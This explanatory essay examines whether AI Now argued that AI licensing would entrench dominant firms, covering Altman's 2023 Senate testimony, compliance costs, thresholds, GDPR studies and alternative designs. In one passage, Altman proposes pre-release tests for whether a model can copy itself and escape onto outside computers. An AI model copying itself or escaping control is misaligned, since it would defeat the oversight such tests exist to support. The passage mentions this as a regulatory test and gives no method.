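# AI Now and the argument that AI licensing would entrench incumbent firms

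## What Altman proposed and what AI Now said

The AI Now Institute, a US research and advocacy group founded in 2017, studies the power of the companies behind artificial intelligence. In the debate over AI regulation, it has become associated with the argument that licensing would entrench incumbents, making the firms that already dominate AI harder to challenge, unless licensing came with antitrust action and structural remedies. Under licensing, a firm would need government permission to develop or release a given AI model, and the government could withdraw that permission. Structural remedies change what a firm may own or which businesses it may combine.

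AI licensing became a subject of active debate on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for it. AI Now distrusted the idea, but its staff made a narrower argument than the one now attributed to the institute, and other people made the bluntest statements about market power.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who in 2023 were AI Now's executive director and managing director, spoke for it most often. Both had advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair business practices and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Kak and Myers West recall in *2023 Landscape* (2023) that the FTC asked several members of the institute in 2021 to advise its chair's office on AI, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month there. Kak and Myers West left the FTC thinking of AI as an industry already covered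 by existing law and centered on a few very large companies.

### Altman's proposal

Altman testified with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. The official record of the hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the issuing agency should be able to take the license away.

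Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do as king or queen for a day. He said he would create a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. Under those standards, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency check whether a model meets the standards. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules himself, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend others.

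The effect of licensing on competition depends largely on where the threshold is set. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. His examples were the ability to influence a person's beliefs or behavior and the ability to help create new biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, could continue to work below the threshold under a different framework. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for models as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks, and not for what models could do at the time.

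These answers do not fit together very well. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, pointed out the same day in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells senators he wants to see A.I. licensed* that open-source chatbots could already influence political views. A license requirement based on that ability would have applied to some of the developers Altman said he wanted to spare.

Altman did raise the danger to smaller firms. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said that America might slow down and let China get ahead, or that the rules might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He expected that group to stay small because few companies could afford to train the most advanced models. He told Senator Cory Booker that this had benefits as well as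 dangers, since regulators would have fewer firms to watch.

Marcus then added regulatory capture to the list of perils. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its rules or regulators to serve its own interests over the public's. Marcus described a government that appears to act while nothing really changes and "we just keep out the little players". Kahn and the technology news site The Verge both credited Altman with raising regulatory capture, but it was Marcus who used the phrase, although Altman had just described the part of the problem that concerns small companies.

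Two senators had similar worries. Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". By the time the hearing closed, then, the Senate Judiciary Committee had the entrenchment worry on its record several times over, and AI Now had no witness at the table. (Altman later changed course. In May 2025, as Cristiano Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported, he and other executives urged Congress to take a hands-off approach.)

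### AI Now before the hearing

On 11 April 2023, five weeks before Altman testified, AI Now published *2023 Landscape*, its main text of that year, so it was not a reply to his testimony. In it, Kak and Myers West call the concentration of economic and political power in the tech industry the core problem that AI presents. They attribute the big companies' dominance to their stores of data, their control of computing power and their standing in Washington as strategic assets against China. They call startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because startups rent the big companies' servers and compete to be bought by them. *2023 Landscape* cites an estimate that the computing to train PaLM, a Google language model, cost $20 million. It also cites a report that Microsoft had threatened to cut off search data to customers who were building rivals to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

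So entrenchment was central to AI Now's thinking before anyone at the hearing proposed a license. In AI Now's view, data and computing power already entrenched the incumbents without one.

Kak and Myers West also warn against making audits and demands for access to company data the main response to harmful AI. They write that such measures do not address the imbalance of power and "risk further entrenching power in the tech industry". Their executive summary and their chapter on large models do not mention government licenses for AI. Their recommendations include bans, moratoria and rules that make companies demonstrate that a product is fit for release. Such rules resemble licensing because both require a firm to prove something before it may sell, so AI Now's objection to Altman's plan cannot have been to the principle of checking a product first.

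In June 2023 the Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, quoted AI Now's sentence about audits in comments to a federal agency that was asking how to hold AI companies to account. The think tank correctly used it as a point about audits. But licensing was widely discussed in Washington that month, and people repeating the warning that audits entrench power could easily have turned it into a warning about licenses. That may be how AI Now came to be credited with the claim about licensing, though this is a guess. The two topics do overlap in one place, because independent audits were the third item in Altman's plan. However, Altman proposed audits to support a license, whereas AI Now objected to audits as the main policy.

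### AI Now after the hearing

Within days, Myers West told The Verge that she was suspicious of the licensing system the witnesses had discussed and expected it to end as "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise". She said companies would announce that they had their licenses, carry on as usual, and not "face any real liability when these systems go wrong".

This is an objection to weak regulation, and it differs from the entrenchment argument more than it may seem to. If getting a license only means ticking a box, the license may protect its holder from courts and critics, but a startup can get one just as easily. A license keeps out competitors only if it is expensive or hard to get. A badly designed scheme might protect license holders in both ways, which is roughly what Marcus had told the senators, but Myers West made only the point about liability.

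Altman had not asked for immunity. He told Graham that companies should bear clear responsibility, and he did not claim the protection of Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. But her prediction concerned a real gap, because his three-point plan contained no liability rule and he told Senator Dick Durbin that he did not yet know what the right one would be.

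She also complained that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about AGI, and Altman's answer to Hirono supports her point. She wanted the conversation to move toward the European Union's draft AI Act, which had no licensing scheme but banned some existing uses of AI, including predictive policing.

The warnings about market power in that article came from two men who ran AI companies. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, compared a license to train models to a license to write code. He thought it would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, which makes open image generators, said that "regulation invariably favours incumbents and can stifle innovation". Both men had a commercial interest in the answer. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist,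 was more open to the idea and could imagine a license for individual developers who train models above some threshold. When the AI Now Institute reposted passages from the article on its website, it included Myers West's remarks but not Delangue's or Mostaque's. Readers who remember the article but not who said what can easily confuse the three speakers' remarks.

Many others made the entrenchment argument that summer. *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group politically far from AI Now, argues that Altman could easily favor licensing when OpenAI was already an incumbent with billions behind it. Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), a July survey of the dispute, quotes nobody from AI Now, but it reports that Stability AI's policy chief worried about a line that would let "a handful of firms" continue cutting-edge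 research while shutting out everyone else. Hawley, who by then supported a form of licensing, told Axios that a regime only the major companies could comply with would defeat the purpose.

Myers West's other comments on the hearing were about trust and access. She told the New York Times, in a remark the AI Now Institute reposted, that it was ironic to hear concern about harm from people "rapidly releasing into commercial use the system responsible for those very harms". In comments quoted in another AI Now Institute post, she attributed the senators' friendliness to Altman's private events with lawmakers, such as a dinner, and said that the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress moves accountability "into the hands of the industry that is benefiting". This is close to an accusation of regulatory capture, but it doesn't involve licenses.

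The AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance*, published in August 2023, lists ways in which industry leaders had made themselves look thoughtful while putting off accountability. One was that they had "asked Congress to create a new agency". Those words link to a news story about Altman's testimony, so they clearly refer to his proposal. The paper criticizes the request as a way to delay accountability and does not mention government licenses. It does contain AI Now's clearest statement that regulation can hurt small firms: frameworks that rely mainly on audits "tend to further empower industry leaders, overburden small businesses" and weaken regulators. AI Now mainly meant audits that companies run themselves or pay contractors to run. Altman had asked for independent audits, so the criticism applies only partly to his plan.

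Kak made a broader version of the point to a House subcommittee on 18 October 2023 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now's Testimony on Data Minimization*, 2023). According to the AI Now Institute's *Transcript*, she said that starting from scratch with new frameworks benefits large industry players because it causes delay and gives "current actors" significant influence over the result. A licensing agency would be a new framework, so her remark covers it by implication. But the advantage she described comes from the process of writing the rules, so an incumbent could benefit even if the final rules were neutral.

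AI Now's closest statement to the claim credited to it appeared in August 2024, in the introduction to *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, a study of the US drug regulator. Looking back at the licensing debate, Myers West and Kak ask whether a scheme like the one Microsoft had lobbied for would bring stronger scrutiny or "tip the scales in favor of incumbents". They present this as one of the unresolved details when the project began, and the study takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. They do say outright that in the drug industry, the Food and Drug Administration is a clear example of "how regulatory hurdles hinder competition between firms". They also argue that companies comply because the agency can keep a product off the market.

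### How much of the claim holds up

AI Now is not known to have said directly that licensing would lock in dominant firms. The closest known wording, from 2024, is phrased as a question.

AI Now distrusted the licensing that Altman proposed, and Myers West said so that same week. It held that a few companies dominate AI, and from April 2023 onward it warned that some kinds of regulation would strengthen them, naming audits first and later new frameworks in general. Together, these positions readily suggest the argument that licensing would entrench incumbents, and Kak and Myers West may well have believed it. But that is an inference from their work, and Delangue is the better source to quote because he stated the argument plainly.

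The condition about antitrust and structural remedies has the least supporting evidence. AI Now campaigned for both in 2023, and its August framework would bar the dominant cloud computing companies from owning large commercial AI models. But AI Now did not present these demands as conditions for accepting licensing.

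## How a license could protect leading firms

How much a license could entrench the leading AI firms depends on how open the market already is. In *2023 Landscape*, Kak and Myers West describe a market that is barely open. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Microsoft's partner OpenAI had built most of the large models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the cloud computing that smaller developers rent. One estimate put the cost of running ChatGPT at $3 million a month. Kak and Myers West doubt that falling costs would change much, because the big companies would keep the expertise they had gained by starting early.

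A license could add to these advantages. It could keep rivals out through compliance costs, standards that incumbents help to write, or conditions that openly released models cannot meet. It could also leave incumbents weakly regulated by shielding them from lawsuits or delaying enforcement while the government builds an agency. AI Now made parts of this argument, and economists, lawyers and even supporters of licensing made the rest.

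### Compliance costs

An applicant for a license has to run tests, write documentation, secure its systems and answer the agency's questions. Much of that work costs about the same for a small firm as for a large one, so it burdens small firms most.

Suppose that getting a license costs any developer $5 million. That is 1% of a $500 million development budget and 50% of a $10 million one. The government could exempt developers with budgets under $100 million, which would remove the small firm's burden, but a developer whose budget reached $100 million would then face the full $5 million cost at once.

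| Development budget | Burden with no exemption | Burden with budgets under $100 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $99 million | 5.1% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |

A firm that grew from $99 million to $100 million would owe $5 million because of its last $1 million of growth. It would have a reason to stay small, or to sell itself to a firm that already had a license. A subsidy that covered the whole cost at $100 million and shrank to nothing at $200 million would make the firm's cost rise gradually instead of all at once.

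The economist Joshua Gans predicted such sales the day after Altman testified. He wrote that a successful startup could go through licensing itself or sell to a licensed incumbent, probably at a price that favored the incumbent. He saw the same pattern in biotechnology, where drug regulation has helped give large pharmaceutical companies an advantage over startups. Gans called a license "about as classic a restriction on entry as you can get" and said antitrust law could not remove the barrier, because the government itself would have created it. But he offered no measurements, and he wrote before anyone had proposed detailed rules.

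*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring developers to get approval for frontier models (the most capable of their time), accepts part of this argument. Approval systems in other industries tend to favor larger and older producers, and firms that apply often may get faster decisions and have to supply less evidence. But the proposal treats the burden on small firms as easy to fix with subsidies and extra help from the regulator. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that makes a qualified case for licensing, also suggests subsidies.

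### Thresholds and the cost of computing

A threshold could exempt small developers altogether. The legal scholar Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that licensing would create an "insurmountable" barrier for many new firms, but he is discussing a license that chatbot providers would need before entering the market, which is broader than what Altman had proposed.

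New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shows how a law can impose duties on large AI developers but not on startups with little revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article from the news site The Paypers, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

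But these are disclosure duties, and a revenue threshold suits them better than it would suit a license. Revenue shows fairly well whether a firm can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to whether its model is dangerous. Elon Musk's company xAI reached a valuation of $24 billion little more than a year after its founding. A firm with that kind of backing could train a very powerful model before it earned enough revenue to need a license.

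A threshold based on computing power comes closer to measuring danger. Anderljung and colleagues discuss one set at 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. They note that computing is expensive, so a developer that crosses such a threshold can probably also afford to comply. But the threshold becomes outdated as training costs fall. According to *Certified Safe*, a model with the capabilities expected at that threshold cost more than $150 million to train in 2024 and would cost about $1 million by 2028.

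That projection is based on two trends. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which reduces it by a factor of 64 over four years. Chips double their performance per dollar about every two years, which lowers the cost by another factor of 4. Together they cut the cost by a factor of 256, from $150 million to roughly $600,000, close to the projected figure.

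Only better chips make it cheaper to reach a fixed computing threshold, and on these numbers reaching it in 2028 would still cost around $37 million. A fixed threshold would therefore still exempt most small developers, but it would miss cheap new models as capable as the ones that once needed a license. If the regulator lowered the threshold to catch those models, it would reach developers with budgets of $1 million, who could not afford a $5 million license. The threshold reply therefore works only if the regulator accepts less safety, because continuing to cover the same capabilities would mean licensing more small firms. *Certified Safe* suggests tiers as a compromise, with simple reporting for smaller projects and full certification for the largest.

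High computing costs may also make licensing matter less than the dispute suggests. The same proposal cites a forecast that training a single leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027. A $5 million license would add half a percent to that cost. AI Now's premise is therefore hard to combine with a strong claim about licensing, because if data and computing power already shut out nearly all rivals, there are few left for a license to exclude.

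The objection is weaker for entrants that can raise billions, since they can afford the fee, but they may not survive the wait for approval. *Certified Safe* estimates that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, while clinical trials for a new drug can take as long as a decade. Nobody proposes a process that long for AI, but even six months would hurt a newcomer with nothing to sell. An incumbent would also have to wait for approval of its next model, but it could keep selling its last one while it waited.

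### Standards written with incumbents' help

A licensing agency has to decide what counts as a safe model, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that rules based on those companies' expertise may lean toward industry's positions. Hiring its own experts would help the agency, but *Certified Safe* cites a figure that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. The standards could end up matching the tests and paperwork that incumbents already produce, while a rival with different methods would have to produce new ones.

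Something similar had begun to happen with audits. The AI Now Institute lists Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and IBM among the companies that had launched their own audit tools or similar programs. When the EU's Digital Services Act required companies to audit for "systemic risks" without prescribing a method, the consulting firm Deloitte proposed its own.

This mechanism depends on incumbents wanting the same rules, and in 2023 they did not. Axios reported that Microsoft backed a licensing agency and suggested computing power as a temporary threshold, while Google and IBM preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle". A standard shaped by incumbents can still be good, since the leading companies may sometimes have the best tests. Anderljung and colleagues propose ordinary safeguards, such as using independent experts, including a wide range of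 groups in rulemaking, and requiring a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw.

### Open models

Axios reported that some people feared licensing would hurt open models first, because an agency would probably want a single party to control each model.

The conditions of a license could protect leading firms without mentioning open models. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers be able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not releasing it openly until that seems safe enough. A company that runs its model on its own servers and sells access can meet this condition by switching the model off, but the developer of an open model cannot meet it because there is no way to recall the copies. Companies that sell access would then no longer have to compete with free alternatives.

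Still, an agency could require the developer of an open model to pass tests before releasing it. It could also exempt open models below a threshold, although others might then train an exempt model further and push it past the threshold. The firm hurt by such rules might be a large one, since the open model that people worried about most in July 2023 was Meta's LLaMA.

AI Now is an unlikely source for this part of the argument, because Kak and Myers West expected open projects to remain dependent on the big companies' computing power. They also criticized the Software Alliance, an industry group, for using what they called a "caricature" of a lone open-source programmer to oppose liability in Europe for the makers of general-purpose models.

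### Lawsuits and delay

A license could help incumbents even if it kept no competitors out, as Myers West's remark about liability implied. If courts treated the license as proof that a developer had taken proper care, people harmed by the developer's model would find it harder to sue.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu describe a similar effect of weak audits in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They write that a poorly designed audit gives false assurance and can even excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce. The largest companies would probably gain most from this kind of legal protection, because they have the most users who might sue. But a license would protect companies in court only if the law made it a defense, and Congress could state that it is not one. Gans would have relied on liability from the start, with developers registering their models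 and then paying for any actual harm, without having to prove safety first.

A license could protect leading firms through delay, the mechanism that AI Now itself described most directly. Six months before Kak warned Congress about starting from scratch, she and Myers West wrote that talk of doing so slows the enforcement of existing law. The FTC had already explained how its powers applied to AI tools used for fraud or sold with false claims. Italy's privacy regulator had banned ChatGPT in March 2023 under ordinary data protection law, without an AI agency. While regulators wait for a new agency, incumbents can sign up customers under lighter supervision. Paul Barrett of New York University told Axios that he expected companies to welcome regulation in general and then find fault with each actual bill, which would prolong the wait.

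However, a government can keep enforcing old laws while it writes new ones, so the argument works only if the promise of an agency distracts regulators. There is also a good-faith reason to go slowly, as Anderljung and colleagues worry that rules written too early could lock in poor tests. Delay may hurt startups too. Gans thought that even a period of open debate about licensing could discourage new firms.

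### How far the case against audits applies

The chapter on audits in *2023 Landscape* contains AI Now's most detailed argument about regulation and corporate power. AI Now complains that nobody has settled what an audit should look for. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first companies to audit algorithms, said she would never take on Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template. AI Now also objects that audits impose procedures, such as inspection and documentation, instead of forbidding something with a bright-line rule. Large companies can then absorb the procedures as a business expense. AI Now contrasts such audits with regulators' inspections that address a narrow question, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms.

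The complaint about vague standards applies fully to licenses. *Certified Safe* calls the difficulty of listing what must be proven about a model perhaps the most threatening challenge to the whole idea. US aviation rules can require that a commercial space launch have no more than 0.0001 expected casualties from certain hazards. Regulators have no comparable figure for an AI model, and a license without clear tests could easily become the checkbox exercise that Myers West expected.

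AI Now's objection to procedures applies less well to licensing than to audits, because a licensing agency can keep a product off the market, while an auditor can only report on it. The criticism would be fair if the agency never refused a license, but a license that was sometimes refused would come close to the proof of fitness that AI Now wanted before release.

In this chapter, AI Now is worried about big companies' power over the public, not about whether startups can afford an audit. It says that audits are generally not meant to deal with competition at all. The claim that compliance costs keep rivals out depends on a further point, that small firms cannot absorb costs that large ones can. AI Now added that point about audits only in August 2023, in *Zero Trust AI Governance*.

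### Evidence from European privacy law

Studies of how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected competition have found mixed results. The GDPR has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018. It is not a licensing law, but it imposed new duties on both large and small firms.

The best-known evidence of entrenchment comes from *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), which tracked the outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. According to the trade publication MediaPost, the average number of advertising vendors per site dropped from 4.35 to 3.29, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Facebook and Google accounted for much of the increase. The overall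 rise had disappeared by the end of 2018, but *Privacy and Market Concentration* reports that the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

Other studies found no such rise. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares EU publishers with publishers elsewhere and estimates that the law left EU sites with 14.79% fewer trackers than they would otherwise have had. The large tracking companies lost ground, the small ones hardly changed, and concentration did not increase.

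*Before and after GDPR* (2021) measures concentration in mobile app tracking with a standard index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. Ten equal firms would score 0.1 and a monopoly 1. Between 2017 and 2020 the score rose from 0.112 to 0.115, but it fell from 0.071 to 0.067 when the researchers gave popular apps more weight. These changes are too small to support either side.

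Small websites may also have lost visits because of the GDPR. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 5,790 websites and finds that the smallest tenth had lost 21.49% of their visits after 18 months. The losses did not shrink steadily with website size, and the study does not establish that compliance costs caused this pattern.

These findings apply only partly to AI. The GDPR did not make firms wait for permission, so these studies cannot show what an approval process would do. It also covered far smaller firms than a frontier license would. But in the vendor study, website operators chose which suppliers to drop, and the best-known suppliers gained. Business customers might likewise choose licensed AI models from well-known companies, even if a threshold exempted smaller developers from licensing.

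### What supporters of licensing concede

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing developers "could have the effect of centralizing power" with the companies that hold licenses. They write that governments should actively work against this when they design the rules. They would reserve licenses for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. The 24 people listed on the paper include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although it notes that not all of them endorse every claim.

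The paper, written partly by employees of the leading AI companies, also calls for powers to stop companies from abusing a dominant position and for governments to support wide access to low-risk, socially useful AI systems. It ties licensing to competition policy more explicitly than AI Now is known to have done.

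## What AI Now wanted instead

On 10 August 2023, three months after Altman testified, AI Now released *Zero Trust AI Governance* with two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Accountable Tech (2023) presented the framework as an antidote to self-regulation. The name means that the government should not just take companies' word that their products are safe.

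The three groups want the US government to enforce existing law first, adopt simple prohibitions, and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. The last demand is close to requiring a license, so it is the best evidence of which parts of Altman's plan AI Now objected to.

### Existing law and bright-line rules

The AI Now Institute and its partners put enforcement first because it can start at once. They list civil rights, consumer protection and competition laws that already apply to AI. They praise the FTC for forcing companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data, which they consider a real deterrent. They also want officials to file briefs in lawsuits over AI harms and to make clear that Section 230 does not protect generative AI. The framework thus covers liability, which Myers West had found missing from the discussion of licensing.

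The groups also proposed bright-line rules, which are simple prohibitions or duties that leave little room for interpretation. These would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, facial recognition in public spaces, and fully automated hiring and firing. They would also ban surveillance advertising and stop companies from collecting sensitive data beyond what a requested product strictly needs.

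Most of these bans would cost small firms very little. A startup can obey a ban on emotion recognition by not selling it, without running tests or filling in forms. The data rules would take more work, because a firm would have to decide what data is strictly necessary and defend that decision if challenged. The groups expect these rules to weaken the largest companies, whose lead in AI they attribute mostly to data. They may be right, but studies of the GDPR are mixed on whether privacy law reduces concentration. An incumbent could also keep the models it had already trained, unless a regulator ordered it to delete them.

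### Separating cloud computing from AI models

The framework's main structural remedy would bar dominant cloud computing companies from owning large commercial AI products or having a beneficial interest in them. A beneficial interest is a right to share in the value of something someone else formally owns, so the ban would cover investments too. The ban targets Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google would have to choose between renting out its servers and selling its own large models, and Microsoft would have to give up its financial interest in OpenAI.

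These companies rent computing power to developers that compete with them, which gives them a reason and a way to favor their own models. The groups also think the arrangement makes AI less safe, because each company rushes out products to keep up with the others.

The idea has a long history in American law. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman, describes a 1906 act that stopped railroads from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake, which left them with no shipments of their own to favor. Narechania and Sitaraman, who thank Myers West for her suggestions, prefer this kind of separation to a rule that merely requires a company to treat its rivals fairly. A regulator can enforce a separation just by checking whether the company is in the forbidden business, whereas enforcing a fairness rule means monitoring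 prices and contracts.

The ban would address a kind of entrenchment that worried AI Now before Altman testified, where challengers depend on a competitor's servers. It would remove three likely buyers of the startups that Gans expected to sell themselves to licensed incumbents. It could also make a regulator more independent. In its 2024 study of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AI Now points out that an agency would probably need cloud computing to test AI systems, and that the main cloud providers sell AI products the agency would have to oversee.

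But the ban would not make a license cheaper or settle who writes the safety standards, how an agency treats open models, whether a license protects its holder in court, or how long companies can operate under light supervision while the government builds an agency. It would also not affect Meta, which is not a major cloud provider, and OpenAI would lose a backer but keep its models. A separated cloud company could still overcharge some customers or turn them away. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore add rules on equal access and pricing, and AI Now and its partners would forbid dominant companies from favoring their business partners or undermining rivals.

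The ban on cloud companies taking stakes in AI developers might also keep some challengers from ever getting started, a drawback the framework does not discuss. Training a large model is enormously expensive, and cloud companies are among the few investors that have both the money and the computers.

### Approval before release

Under the framework's third principle, a company would have to document the harms it could reasonably foresee, explain how it would reduce them, and show that its product works as advertised. Regulators could require further tests or changes before approval. Once they approved a system, a public version of its documentation would go into a federal database.

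This is pre-market approval, meaning a company may not sell a product until a regulator accepts evidence about it. Altman's revocable license would have covered a model rather than a finished product, but a company waiting to launch would notice little difference.

AI Now and its partners use drug regulation as their guide. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, so a company developing a drug knows from the start that it may never be allowed to sell it. The groups add that this is "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'" and that AI rules would have to be faster and more flexible. They do not say which agency would give the approval.

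Altman wanted licenses only above a threshold, but AI Now's framework covers large AI models and automated decision systems generally, including software that screens job applicants. The framework has no exemption for small firms, so a startup selling such software would have to prove its product harmless, though it would not have needed a license under Altman's plan. If fixed compliance costs entrench incumbents, AI Now's plan could do so in more markets than Altman's.

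The groups' partial answer is that tests should fit the product, so a hiring tool would not need every test that a general-purpose language model does. But they also want annual assessments of each system's effects on civil rights and privacy, with independent audits, after complaining that frameworks based mainly on audits overburden small businesses. They could reply that their audits would support bans and approval instead of replacing them. That addresses the complaint that audits are weak, but small firms would still have to pay for them.

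### What AI Now took from drug regulation

For its 2024 study, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, AI Now brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether AI needed its own version of the drug regulator. The study calls pre-market approval potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, because companies have the most reason to cooperate before they can sell. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can still seek a recall, but it has weaker powers and a weaker record. American regulators mostly deal with AI at this later stage, and large tech companies can treat the fines as a routine expense.

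The study finds that approval suits applications better than base models, the general-purpose models that developers build applications on. Before a clinical trial, the FDA and the drug company agree on an end point, a measurable outcome such as a smaller tumor. A tool that detects early signs of a disease could have an end point too. A base model has no single purpose, so nobody can list all the ways it might fail. For base models, the study suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system. It also recommends mandatory documentation, including of training data, so that others can evaluate the applications built on them.

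AI Now therefore disagrees with Altman about what the government should approve. He wanted to license the most capable general-purpose models, which AI Now considers the hardest products to approve. AI Now also doubts that computing power is a good threshold, arguing that risk depends heavily on where people use a system. The Biden administration's threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the largest model then in use, so it exempted every existing system.

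Altman's choice is defensible. If a model can help someone create a biological weapon, a regulator that checks applications one by one will miss anyone who uses the model directly. An agency can also test for a particular dangerous ability without listing every possible use. But Altman's tests would cover only danger, while AI Now wants companies to prove that their products work, as drug companies must. Without evidence of a benefit, a regulator cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking.

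The study concedes that approval hinders competition between drug firms, but it discusses the burden on small AI companies only briefly. It says that documentation could make development more expensive and that startups may worry that bigger rivals will learn from what they disclose. It suggests considering whether the regulator should publish enough information for the public to check its assessments, rather than everything a company submits. It also calls for investment in tools for tracking changes to AI systems, which would ease the burden on smaller firms. These ideas are sensible, but they would do little for a startup that runs out of money while waiting for approval.

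The study also warns about how an agency gets its money. By one 2022 estimate, fees from drug companies fund 65% of the FDA's work, and the FDA must report to those companies on how it uses the fees. This may help explain why the study does not endorse a new AI agency, despite its praise for pre-market approval. When asked whether AI needs an FDA, many participants answered, "No, at least not in that exact form."

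### Two other designs

Other critics of concentrated power in AI disagreed about whether licensing could be part of the solution. Narechania and Sitaraman, who circulated a draft of their article in October 2023, list it among their tools against monopoly, alongside separation and equal access. They think a few firms already dominate parts of the industry and probably will continue to. They prefer rules that apply in advance because antitrust lawsuits take years and deal with one case at a time.

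They give three traditional reasons for restricting entry to a market. One is safety, as with airlines and nuclear plants. Another is to prevent wasteful competition. American railroads, for example, built rival tracks at great expense, fought price wars and then went bankrupt or merged. The third is universal service. If electricity companies compete only for customers in cities, who are cheap to serve, rural customers may go without power, so a government may limit entry and require the chosen company to serve everyone.

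The last two reasons involve accepting a protected incumbent and demanding something in return. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that licensing rules could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and AI developers to offer fair prices and equal access. A license would then give the government power over firms that were going to dominate anyway. In the version published in 2024, they also propose creating some competition directly, through a cloud for AI research that universities, nonprofits and the government would own together.

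Their plan depends on regulators enforcing the duties for as long as the protection lasts. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) describes a case in which the protection outlasted the duties. Tom Wheeler, who wrote it, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, and the agency oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. He writes that broadcasting licenses were supposed to encourage competition, fairness and a variety of voices, but the industry got those duties weakened or removed. Broadcasters kept their exclusive rights, which brought them money and then political influence.

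Wheeler calls a license a "golden ticket" for incumbents. He also thinks that open models would make AI licensing impractical, much as cheap equipment makes it hard to stop pirate radio; the FCC once shut down a station that was just a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He would keep the other two parts of Altman's idea, safety standards and a new agency to enforce them, but apply the standards to every AI developer. His model is the FCC's certification of electronic devices, under which even Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet the agency's criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal.

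The comparison with radio is imperfect because a radio license keeps other stations off the same frequency in the same place, whereas an agency could license any number of AI developers. Wheeler himself says that AI models are not scarce like the airwaves. His better evidence is that license holders kept their privileges while their duties faded, which is a serious problem for Narechania and Sitaraman's plan. His own alternative is also closer to a license than he suggests, because a standard that a toy must meet before a company can sell it controls entry to the market.

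AI Now would probably also distrust Wheeler's proposal that companies, government and civil society write standards of behavior together. He admires the technical standards that industry develops because they keep up with new technology, but *Zero Trust AI Governance* rejects any system that leaves key parts of regulation to industry.

### Whether AI Now opposes licensing itself

AI Now does not seem to oppose government permission as such, since it has asked for approval before release since 2023. It objected to Altman's plan over weak accountability and delay, and by 2024 it also doubted that base models were the right thing to approve. It wanted to reduce the market power of the largest companies whether or not the government licensed AI. So it mostly objects to licensing that leaves liability and market power unchanged. But AI Now is not known to have described a license it would accept,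 and adding a liability rule and a separation of cloud companies might not have won its support.

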